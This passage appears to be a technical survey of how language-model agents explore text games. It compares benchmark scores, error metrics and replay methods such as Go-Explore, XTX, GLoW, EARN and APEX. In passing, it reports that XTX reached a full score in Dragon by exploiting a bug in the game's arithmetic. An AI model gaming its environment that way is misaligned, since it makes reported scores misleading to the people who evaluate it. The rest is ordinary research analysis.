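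In AlfWorld, the additional observations came with only one more success in 36 attempts. Part of the reason is that all new text counts equally, so opening a fifth empty drawer adds as much to the count as finding the pillow. After finding the pillow, the agent still has to pick it up, carry it to the armchair and put it down, using commands the game accepts. Ye and colleagues similarly found, when they separated exploring from acting, that summaries from weak explorers did not help the acting agent.

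In Jericho, new rooms and points are even less closely linked. In four of the 54 games, a known solution scores nothing in the first 50 turns and reaches the full score by turn 100, so an agent could explore such a game widely and still score zero.

The turn limit can't explain why these four models scored under 6% on Jericho, because known solutions score 58% in the same 100 turns. Auto-Explore scored lower than the best prompt with all four models, but each gap is less than twice the combined standard error, so the results don't show that exploring did harm. Mistral's gap of 0.45 percentage points, averaged over 54 games, is equivalent to losing 24 points in one game. The most cautious conclusion is that Auto-Explore made no measurable difference on Jericho relative to the best prompt.

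### Why one model has several AlfWorld scores

Qwen-2.5 7B with ReAct scored 2.78% on AlfWorld in Gurjar and colleagues' test. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports 31.2% for the same model and prompting style. Gaps this large are common because agents labeled ReAct can receive different information.

The most likely cause of the difference is that TALES does not give the agent a list of valid actions. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the AlfWorld prompt for Qwen2.5 models includes every valid action at each step, with an instruction to choose one. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) also gives its ReAct agent a list, but limits episodes to 25 steps. TALES allows four times as many steps, but the agent has to work out the commands for itself.

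*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with ReAct on AlfWorld. The model solved 95.8% of tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, but none that involve cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object under a lamp. Since it can find and move objects, it may be failing the other tasks because it phrases the commands wrongly. AlfWorld's reply to a wrong guess, "Nothing happens", would not help it find the right wording.

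Cui and colleagues measured the value of such information in TextWorld with Qwen3-8B:

| Information added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Command templates and rules of the game | 28% |
| Command templates | 32% |
| Valid actions at every turn | 39% |

An agent can get the command templates with one exploratory command, "help", which the standard TALES prompt suggests. Putting the templates in the prompt raised this model's score by 14 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had failed to type "help" or had failed to use the answer.

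The number of tasks also affects how precise a score is. *ACCORD* (2026) used 109 AlfWorld tasks, so one success changes its score by less than a point, compared with more than eight points in a single run of TALES.

The way an agent submits its commands can greatly change its score. When Claude Opus 4.8 typed its commands as plain text, it often went on to invent the game's replies and further turns, then treated them as real. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 Jericho responses. On matched games, the model's average best score was 5.3% with plain text and 38.9% with a tool that submits one action at a time.

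In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.1% on AlfWorld after reinforcement learning. The 2.78% score therefore mostly reflects the model's ability in an unfamiliar interface, not a fixed limit for models of its size.

### Where stronger models lose points

The strongest models nearly solve the four synthetic environments without any special exploration method. Cui and colleagues tested 76 model configurations, mostly with five runs per task. These are some of their average scores after at most 100 turns:

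| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.6 | 81.9 | 8.3 | 51.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, one run | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 24.9 |
| *Known solution* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58.2 |

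The best models score much higher on Jericho when they have more turns. With 500 turns, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 57.0%, up from 20.0% at 100 turns. Known solutions reach 95.8% in 500 turns, about 29 percentage points more than Astra. In 29 of the 54 games, none of Astra's five runs reached the maximum score, although known solutions reach it within 500 turns in 21 of those 29.

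These scores are a poor measure of exploration because the models' training data includes material about the games. Astra's reasoning summary for its first turn of *Zork* included "I know the classic walkthrough". According to Cui and colleagues, Astra seems to differ from earlier models less in what it remembers than in how it recovers. Earlier models began a remembered solution but got stuck repeating unproductive actions after a death or another surprise, whereas Astra recovered and finished the sequence.

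Cui and colleagues also compared five strong models that reason at length with five that don't, over 54 Jericho games and five runs of each:

| Measure | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| Runs that finish the game | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of new observations in the last quarter of a run | 37.9% | 52.8% |
| First-time commands that lead somewhere new | 65.8% | 76.5% |
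| Runs that gain points in the last 25 turns | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Commands that the parser rejects | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs with a repeating cycle of commands | 52.4% | 51.2% |

The models with higher scores found more new observations late in the game. They also reasoned better in general, so this doesn't show that the new observations caused the higher scores. Even among these higher-scoring models, two-thirds of runs gained no points in the last 25 turns, although more than half of the observations in the last quarter were new.

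Repetition differed much less than scores did. About half the runs in each group contained a repeating cycle. This measure doesn't include how long the cycles lasted, but it suggests that the difference in scores doesn't come from avoiding loops altogether. Loops may matter more for weak models. Cui and colleagues' detectors for repeated failed commands and references to missing objects flagged an average of 127.6 failures per game for Qwen2.5-7B across TALES, compared with 4.4 for Claude Fable 5. Qwen's figure is above 100 apparently because a single turn can count more than once.

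Late discoveries may also predict which models benefit from a longer game. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 turns instead of 100, and the largest gain on Jericho was 16.4 points. The models' gains correlated with measures of how they played the other four environments, with a rank correlation of up to 0.93. But 0.93 is the highest result from several measures, based on only seven models with one run each, so the true relationship is probably weaker.

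### Separating two kinds of error

A score alone can't show whether an agent failed to find something or failed to use it. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* measures the two failures separately on grid maps. The agent sees only its own cell and the directions it can move. Some cells contain tasks that it can complete only after completing tasks in other cells, and it wins by completing a final goal. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help.

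At each step, a program checks whether there are unvisited cells next to visited ones, and whether any tasks are *pending*, meaning that the agent has found them and met their requirements. This determines what a sensible agent could do:

| Situation | Sensible action |
|---|---|
| No task is pending | Explore |
| The final goal is pending | Go to the goal |
| Other tasks are pending and the agent has seen the whole map | Complete a task |
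| Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a sensible destination nor gets closer to one. The program counts it as an exploration error in the first situation, an exploitation error in the second and third, and both in the fourth. It then divides the number of exploration errors by the number of steps on which exploring was sensible, and does the same for exploitation.

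This rule would miss an agent that paces between two destinations, since every step gets closer to one of them. The program therefore also calculates a *stale score* from the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of closed loops in the agent's path. For each connection between two cells, $e_t$ counts the crossings after the second. For each cell, $n_t$ counts the visits after the second. When there are several destinations, any move that raises $S_t$ is an error. Two crossings are allowed because, in graph theory, an efficient explorer may have to go down a dead end and back but never needs to cross the same connection a third time.

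Suppose the agent is in the middle of a corridor, with unvisited cells some way beyond each end, and keeps changing direction:

| Move | Cell reached | Extra crossings | Extra visits | Stale score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 | middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | right | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
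| 6 | middle | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 7 | left | 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |

The first look in each direction does not count as an error. The errors begin on the agent's third visit to the middle, counting its start there as the first. If no task is pending, all four errors are exploration errors.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error predicted 94.7% of the variation in success rates, whereas the exploitation error predicted almost none.

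That correlation comes partly from the game's design. An agent can't win without finding the tasks, and the step limit is three times the number of open cells, so wasted steps reduce its chance of success. An agent that never finds a task also has few opportunities to make exploitation errors. The result is good evidence that searching well matters on these maps, but it doesn't show that searching is the main difficulty in other games.

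A low exploration error also doesn't mean that an agent explores a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both always won, but in the second half of their runs Gemini explored more, while Claude tended to go straight to the goal. In AlfWorld, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trained agent that searched more places than a comparison agent but found the target in fewer steps. It did so by wasting fewer steps, which a simple count of different observations doesn't measure.

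### When an exploration error is a memory error

Park and colleagues then had a program add a summary to the prompt at every turn. It lists the cells the agent has visited, the unvisited cells it can reach and the tasks that are ready. All of this was already in the history, so the summary contained no new information. Each success rate comes from 27 runs:

| Model and prompt | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
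|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

The summary removed more than 80% of both models' exploration errors, so most of these errors came from losing track of the map rather than from reluctance to explore. *ACCORD* gives weaker evidence of the same problem in AlfWorld. It adds a second agent that works out the state of the house from earlier replies. This raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 70.6% to 78.0% and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's from 80.7% to 88.1%, a gain of only eight out of 109 tasks for each model.

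An instruction to explore also helped on the grid, where GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors and won most often when its prompt told it to prioritize unvisited cells. Prompt Explore, which gives the vaguer advice to choose "a more exploratory command", lowered scores in most TextWorld comparisons. The grid prompt may work better because unvisited cells are easier to identify than exploratory commands.

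Giving the tasks meaningful names had mixed effects. When Park and colleagues turned the tasks into steps for cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 won nine of 20 runs instead of three, and its exploration error fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won five of 20 either way. With the pasta steps, it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors, perhaps because the familiar recipe led it to favor tasks it already knew about. Twenty runs are too few to be sure of either pattern.

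### How much of the shortfall is exploration

Auto-Explore recovered between 16% and 32% of the points that zero-shot prompting missed in TextWorld, depending on the model, and between 2% and 20% in ScienceWorld. On Jericho, it recovered less than 3% of the gap between each model's score and that of the known solutions. These figures are a rough estimate of how much this kind of exploration can recover, and a better explorer might recover more.

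Small models explore poorly. Grams and colleagues told models to explore grids of rooms, then calculated the share of the maximum reward that was still out of reach because the agent had not found it. By the last episode, this share was 49% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 40% for Mistral Small, compared with 32% for an agent that moved at random and 6% for o1-mini, a reasoning model. But a better model also improves many abilities besides exploration. With the zero-shot prompt, moving from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B raised the ScienceWorld score by 39 points, while adding Auto-Explore to the 8B model raised it by just over one point.

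In the synthetic games, much of the small models' shortfall comes from repeating failed commands, not knowing the right wording and losing track of what they have seen. The first two are at least partly failures to explore. The third is a memory problem, although it can look like poor exploration.

The balance is different for the strongest models on Jericho. In 100 turns, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points fewer than the known solutions, and the detectors flagged an average of 7.1 failures per game. At Astra's average of 0.25 points per turn, losing one turn to each failure would explain only about two of the 33 points. This is a rough estimate, because a failure that derails a plan can waste more than one turn.

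Most of the remaining gap probably comes from planning and puzzle-solving, together with the exploration needed to find clues. Cui and colleagues reach a similar view from the transcripts and say the central bottleneck is choosing actions that lead toward the goal. Their detectors can't break that bottleneck down further because they can't tell useful exploration from wasted turns. Park and colleagues can make that distinction on their grids only because the game tells the agent what each task requires, whereas in Jericho the puzzle is often to work out those requirements.

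## Exploring over repeated attempts at the same game

An agent with only one attempt at a game uses up turns when it explores, and sometimes loses the whole game. An agent that can restart can exploit what it already knows in order to explore further. It first repeats the commands that worked last time to reach the furthest point it knows, and only then tries something new. If the new command kills it, it loses only the rest of that attempt and can return to the same point in the next one.

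Exploring only after reaching the end of a known route matters because the longer the route, the more likely exploring earlier is to throw the agent off it. Suppose the furthest known room is 50 commands from the start, and the agent types a random command 10% of the time along the way. If any random command throws it off the route, it reaches the room in $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its attempts. In a deterministic game, an agent that explores only after arriving reaches the room every time.

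### Go-Explore and its archive

*First return, then explore* (2020) calls this failure to get back "derailment". The remedy comes from an earlier paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), which tested it on Atari video games. The algorithm groups similar game states into cells. For each cell, it saves the route that reached it, the route's score and length, and how many times it has chosen the cell. It then repeatedly chooses a cell, returns to it without exploring, and takes random actions from there.

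The choice of cell is a random draw that favors neglected cells. *TopoExplore* (2026) writes out the weights. Their main terms have the form

$$w\left(\frac{1}{v+\epsilon}\right)^{p},$$

where $v$ is a count, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $w$ and $p$ are settings. With $p = 0.5$, this term is about four times as large for a cell chosen once as for one chosen 16 times. The formula uses three counts: how often the program has seen the cell, how often it has chosen it, and how often it has chosen it since exploring from there last led to something new or better. It has no term for points.

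*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) adapted the method to text games. It turns the words of an observation into numbers, adds the current score, and rounds the result to define a cell. Two rooms with the same description are different cells if the agent's score has changed, whereas DORA's rule against repeats would treat them as the same situation.

### XTX: imitate first, then explore

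In *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022) built the same idea into a trained agent called XTX ("eXploit-Then-eXplore"). It has two policies and switches from one to the other during each episode.

The first policy imitates the agent's own past successes. It is a small network that predicts the next command from the current observation and the last two commands. The researchers regularly retrain it on ten past trajectories, which are complete records of an episode. To pick each one, they first draw a score $u$ with probability

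$$P(u) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the different scores reached so far. They then take a trajectory with that score, almost always the shortest. If the agent has reached scores of 0, 10 and 40, it draws 40 about 79% of the time. Lower scores stay in the mix so that the agent doesn't commit to a route that leads to a dead end.

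The second policy explores. It estimates the future reward of each valid command, and its training reward includes a bonus for unfamiliar effects. Another network predicts the command from the text before and after it, and the bonus grows with the prediction error.

A single number, which the researchers also call lambda although it is unrelated to DORA's, mixes the two:

$$\pi_\lambda = \lambda\,\pi_{\text{explore}} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{imitate}} .$$

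During the first phase, lambda is $1/(2T)$, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in the episode, so the agent makes fewer than 0.5 exploratory choices on average in this phase. Lambda rises to 1 when the agent matches the best score in the ten trajectories or has played as many steps as the longest of them. The agent then has at least 50 steps left to explore.

In *Zork I*, XTX averaged 103.4 points out of 350 over its last 100 episodes, compared with 44.1 for the best baseline. That baseline uses XTX's exploration policy alone from the first step, so the comparison isolates the benefit of returning to states reached in earlier episodes before exploring.

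Across 12 Jericho games, XTX averaged 56.3% of the maximum score, including a full score in *Dragon*, where it exploited a bug in the game's arithmetic. In the other 11 games, the published scores average 32% of the maximum for the exploration policy alone, 45% for an agent that returns and then types random valid commands, and 52% for XTX. Most of the gain therefore comes from returning first. In *Zork I*, however, the agent that returned and then acted at random scored only 34.1 points, so what the agent does after it returns also matters.

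A small amount of exploration in the first phase is also important. When Tuyls and colleagues set lambda to 0 in that phase, the agent got completely stuck in *Zork I*. Setting lambda to 0.5 throughout also worked poorly.

XTX needed 800,000 game steps per game and a list of valid commands at every step. The researchers added commands from known solutions to that list for eight of the 12 games, but not for *Zork I*. Without these additions, XTX's best score in *Ludicorp* was 23 instead of 91.

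### GLoW: several attempts from one saved state

A language model has already learned in training that a sword is useful against a troll, so it should need far fewer attempts. It can also plan its exploration in writing. In an example from *Meta-TTL* (2026), one model writes a list of commands and another types them into *Balances*, a game about collecting spells. One list starts with commands that have already worked, then adds one untested idea, casting a wing-growing spell on a horse and riding it. Over six episodes of at most 50 steps each, the score rose from 10 to 25.

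*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) kept the archive of saved states but replaced the formula with a language model, which picks the most promising state. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, developed this into GLoW. It stores the five highest-scoring trajectories in full, along with an archive of the states it has discovered. It then works in a cycle:

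1. The model reads the five trajectories and writes an analysis of what earned points, where attempts got stuck and what remains unexplored.
2. It reads this analysis next to a list of the archived states, with each state's description, inventory, score, number of steps and number of visits, and picks one.
3. A program replays the saved commands that lead to that state.
4. The model plays up to 50 steps from there, three times. After each attempt, it compares the attempts so far with the five best trajectories and writes notes on two to four important situations, including which commands helped and which to avoid. The next attempt has these notes in its prompt.
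5. The program updates the trajectories and the archive.

The game supplies a list of valid commands, but the model may type others. In Kim and Hwang's illustration, an agent reaches the cellar in *Zork I* and loses to the troll because it has no sword. Taking the sword earns no points, so a score-based rule would give the agent no reason to take it. Comparing several attempts can show that the agent needed the sword to beat the troll.

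Kim and Hwang prove that comparing $m$ attempts reduces the variance of an action's estimated value by a factor of $m$. The proof assumes independent attempts and a numerical average. In GLoW, each attempt builds on notes from the previous one and the model writes its comparison in words, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the same reduction in variance.

GLoW used GPT-4.1-mini and 1,000 game steps. The table shows average scores over three runs. The first three columns give the best score in each run.

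| Game | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX, average of last 100 episodes | XTX, best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 | 152.7 |
| *Deephome* | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| *Ludicorp* | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| *Enchanter* | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 66.7 |
| *Balances* | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

XTX's best scores are higher than GLoW's in all five games, although XTX had extra commands on its list in every game except *Zork I*. Kim and Hwang instead compare GLoW's best scores with XTX's averages, and conclude that GLoW nearly matches XTX in *Deephome* and *Ludicorp* and beats it in *Enchanter*. GLoW's advantage is that it used 800 times fewer steps.

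Memorized maps probably explain little of GLoW's success. When Kim and Hwang asked GPT-4.1-mini for directions between rooms in *Zork I* without showing it the game, the model was right 11% of the time. The test didn't cover whether the model remembered puzzle solutions.

The comparison with ReAct also gives GLoW an advantage. ReAct played 20 separate episodes of 50 steps, so it could never see anything more than 50 steps from the start, while GLoW could begin from a state far into the game. Kim and Hwang's formula for the number of returns counts only exploratory steps, which suggests that the steps GLoW took to replay the route there didn't count toward its budget. In *Deephome*, this greater depth may explain most of GLoW's gain over ReAct, since Intelligent Go-Explore has the same advantage and scored almost as well as GLoW. It can't explain the result in *Zork I*, where Intelligent Go-Explore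 scored lower than ReAct.

Making several attempts from each state helped most in *Ludicorp*, where GLoW scored 34.0 with one attempt, 73.7 with three and 53.3 with five. With five attempts per state, GLoW has fewer chances to return to a different state. Kim and Hwang chose three attempts after seeing results on these same games, which tends to make that setting look better than it is.

### EARN: keeping a good result

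Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, use replay for a different purpose. Their method, EARN, uses a language model with fixed weights, here a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Every episode starts at the beginning of the game, so the agent doesn't choose a saved state to start from. The agent explores without replaying anything until the last four episodes.

EARN stores its best route, with the situation before each command, and a record of *credits*, numbers that estimate how much a command helped in a given situation. The size of a credit depends on a *progress frontier*, the highest score the agent has reached in at least two of its last five episodes. The frontier never falls. A program takes the best episode from every block of five and gives credit to the commands that led up to each gain in score. If the gain goes beyond the frontier, the last command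 gets 1 and the earlier ones get at least 0.5. If it only repeats known progress, the last command gets 0.02. A second set of credits, calculated after every episode, has less weight in the agent's choices.

At each step, the model proposes five commands and divides 100 points of confidence among them. The program converts these into probabilities $p^0(a)$ and adjusts them:

$$p(a) \propto p^0(a)\,\exp\bigl(0.75\,\hat A(a)\bigr),$$

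where $\hat A(a)$ compares the command's credit with those of the other proposals. A lead of one unit slightly more than doubles a command's odds against another. In one *ZTUU* game, the adjustment raised the probability of "north" from 60% to 76%.

This makes the agent less likely to keep choosing commands that always earn the same points. It doesn't reward a command for being untested, so new commands have to come from the model's proposals.

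In the last four episodes, a program replays the stored route as long as the situation matches the record and the next command is available. If a check fails, the model takes over. In the final episode of that *ZTUU* session, the program replayed 22 commands and earned 12 points before a check failed, and the model then earned another 10.

The table compares EARN's average score over the last four episodes with the best of five other methods that learn between episodes:

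| Game | 30 episodes of 30 steps: EARN / best other | 50 of 50: EARN / best other | 70 of 70: EARN / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deephome* | 19.3 / 19.0 | 23.0 / 15.0 | 64.0 / 51.5 |
| *Detective* | 190.0 / 172.5 | 340.0 / 310.0 | 320.0 / 315.0 |
| *Zork I* | 47.5 / 42.3 | 54.0 / 47.5 | 59.0 / 42.0 |
| *Zork III* | 4.0 / 2.5 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.0 |
| *ZTUU* | 20.8 / 6.3 | 27.0 / 8.8 | 19.5 / 20.0 |

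These budgets allow at most 900, 2,500 and 4,900 game steps. The measure favors EARN because it scores the same four episodes in which EARN stops exploring and repeats its best route. Without replay, EARN's 30-episode score fell from 20.8 to 12.0 in *ZTUU* and from 4.0 to 3.0 in *Zork III*, though both were still higher than any other method's. The final-episode scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a single session per method, so small leads such as the one in *Deephome* over 30 episodes are weak evidence that one method is better.

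### When memory narrows the search

Remembering earlier attempts can also reduce exploration. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with no memory between episodes with Reflexion, which writes a critique of each attempt and reads it before the next. In a small maze, Reflexion settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80, which the agent without memory sometimes found by chance. In most of the three Jericho games tested, Reflexion likewise had a higher average score but a lower best score than the agent without memory.

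*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested learning between attempts in 20 new text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player chooses from a list of actions and plays five or ten episodes. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game.

In the ten games that stayed the same between episodes, the researchers compared the three highest-scoring people in each game with Claude Opus 5 under six memory methods. They measured the similarity of consecutive episodes as $2M/(|a|+|b|)$, where $M$ is the number of matching actions and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two action sequences. Similarity averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people beat their previous best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

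Li and colleagues conclude that people vary their strategies more, while agents tend to reuse what has worked. The difference in similarity supports this, although one of the six methods kept no memory between episodes, so its repetition can't come from reusing past successes. The recovery figures are weaker evidence because the human figure is based on 39 drops in score, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The researchers also picked these people for their high peak scores, which favors players who set new records. The average participant peaked at 43.6% of the reference score, lower than most agents tested.

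A written memory can stop an agent from exploring, as happened to an Opus 5 agent playing *GemForge*, a game in which the player combines gems to make more valuable ones. The agent used EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt between episodes. It had tried one combination of higher-level gems, jade with opal, and got slag. The prompt for its fifth episode then included an instruction never to combine gems of the second or third level, which ruled out untried combinations, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three episodes.

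UCB1 would instead try the untested combinations first. In the *Meta-TTL* example, the model also handled failure more carefully. When the game rejected a guess that the agent had carried out exactly, the model dropped that guess and proposed another.

An agent that keeps the complete record of past episodes avoids treating one failure as a general rule. This method had the largest average improvement from early to late episodes across three models, at 11.4 points, compared with 10.0 for Reflexion and 6.2 for EvoTest. But Reflexion had a slightly higher average peak, at 60.0 compared with 57.6.

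### Choosing a saved state as a bandit problem

Bandit rules fit single commands poorly, but saved states are a better match. The agent has a list of them, can return to any of them, and knows how often it has done so and what it earned. It seems reasonable to infer that a rule like UCB would fit this choice better, but most of these methods choose in some other way:

| Method | Options | How it chooses | Role of visit counts |
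|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | saved cells | random draw, weighted by a formula | main part of the formula |
| XTX | past trajectories to imitate | random draw, favoring high scores and short routes | none |
| GLoW | saved states | the language model picks from a list | the model sees them |
| EARN | none, always restarts at the beginning | no choice | none |
| APEX | sub-goals | Thompson sampling by default | part of the formula |

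Kim and Hwang cite UCB as the inspiration for GLoW, which analyzes both what a state has achieved and what it might still lead to. However, GLoW does not calculate a UCB score. *Play with Emotion* (2022), which isn't about text games, tested a UCB-inspired rule for choosing saved cells.

APEX comes closest to a bandit algorithm in a text game, although it chooses what to attempt next instead of where to return. A language model builds a map of sub-goals, such as "collect the brass lantern", and records which ones depend on others. Whenever the agent finishes or fails a sub-goal, a bandit rule picks the next one from those whose requirements the agent has met. Untried sub-goals come first. For each of the others, the rule draws a value from a normal distribution whose mean is the sub-goal's average reward and whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of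 tries. The agent can use UCB or epsilon-greedy instead.

A sub-goal's reward includes part of the later rewards it makes possible, so finding a key earns some credit for the treasure behind the door it unlocks. This addresses a weakness of bandit rules that learn only from immediate points. With Gemini 3 Flash, APEX averaged 73.0 in *Zork I* over the last five of 50 episodes, compared with 59.8 for the best baseline. In *Deephome*, it averaged 103.4, compared with 56.8.

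With its version of Thompson sampling, the agent can still abandon a sub-goal too early. If a sub-goal earns nothing on its first two tries, its average and variance are both zero, so by the published formula every later draw is zero. The agent will hardly ever choose it over a sub-goal that has earned points. UCB's bonus would eventually make the agent try it again.

UCB doesn't fit saved states perfectly either. It is designed to achieve a high average reward, whereas the goal of exploration is to find the best single result. A state that leads nowhere nine times and to a treasure on the tenth may be worth more than its average suggests. A state also becomes less valuable once the agent has tried everything nearby, while standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays the same. Go-Explore addresses this second problem directly by counting how many times a state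 has been chosen since it last led to a discovery.

The archive also holds too many states for a rule that first tries each one once, because GLoW may return to a saved state as few as five times in 1,000 steps. A program would have to group the states or start with estimates from the language model. Kim and Hwang didn't test a UCB formula on GLoW's archive, so their results don't show whether the model chooses better than a simple rule would.
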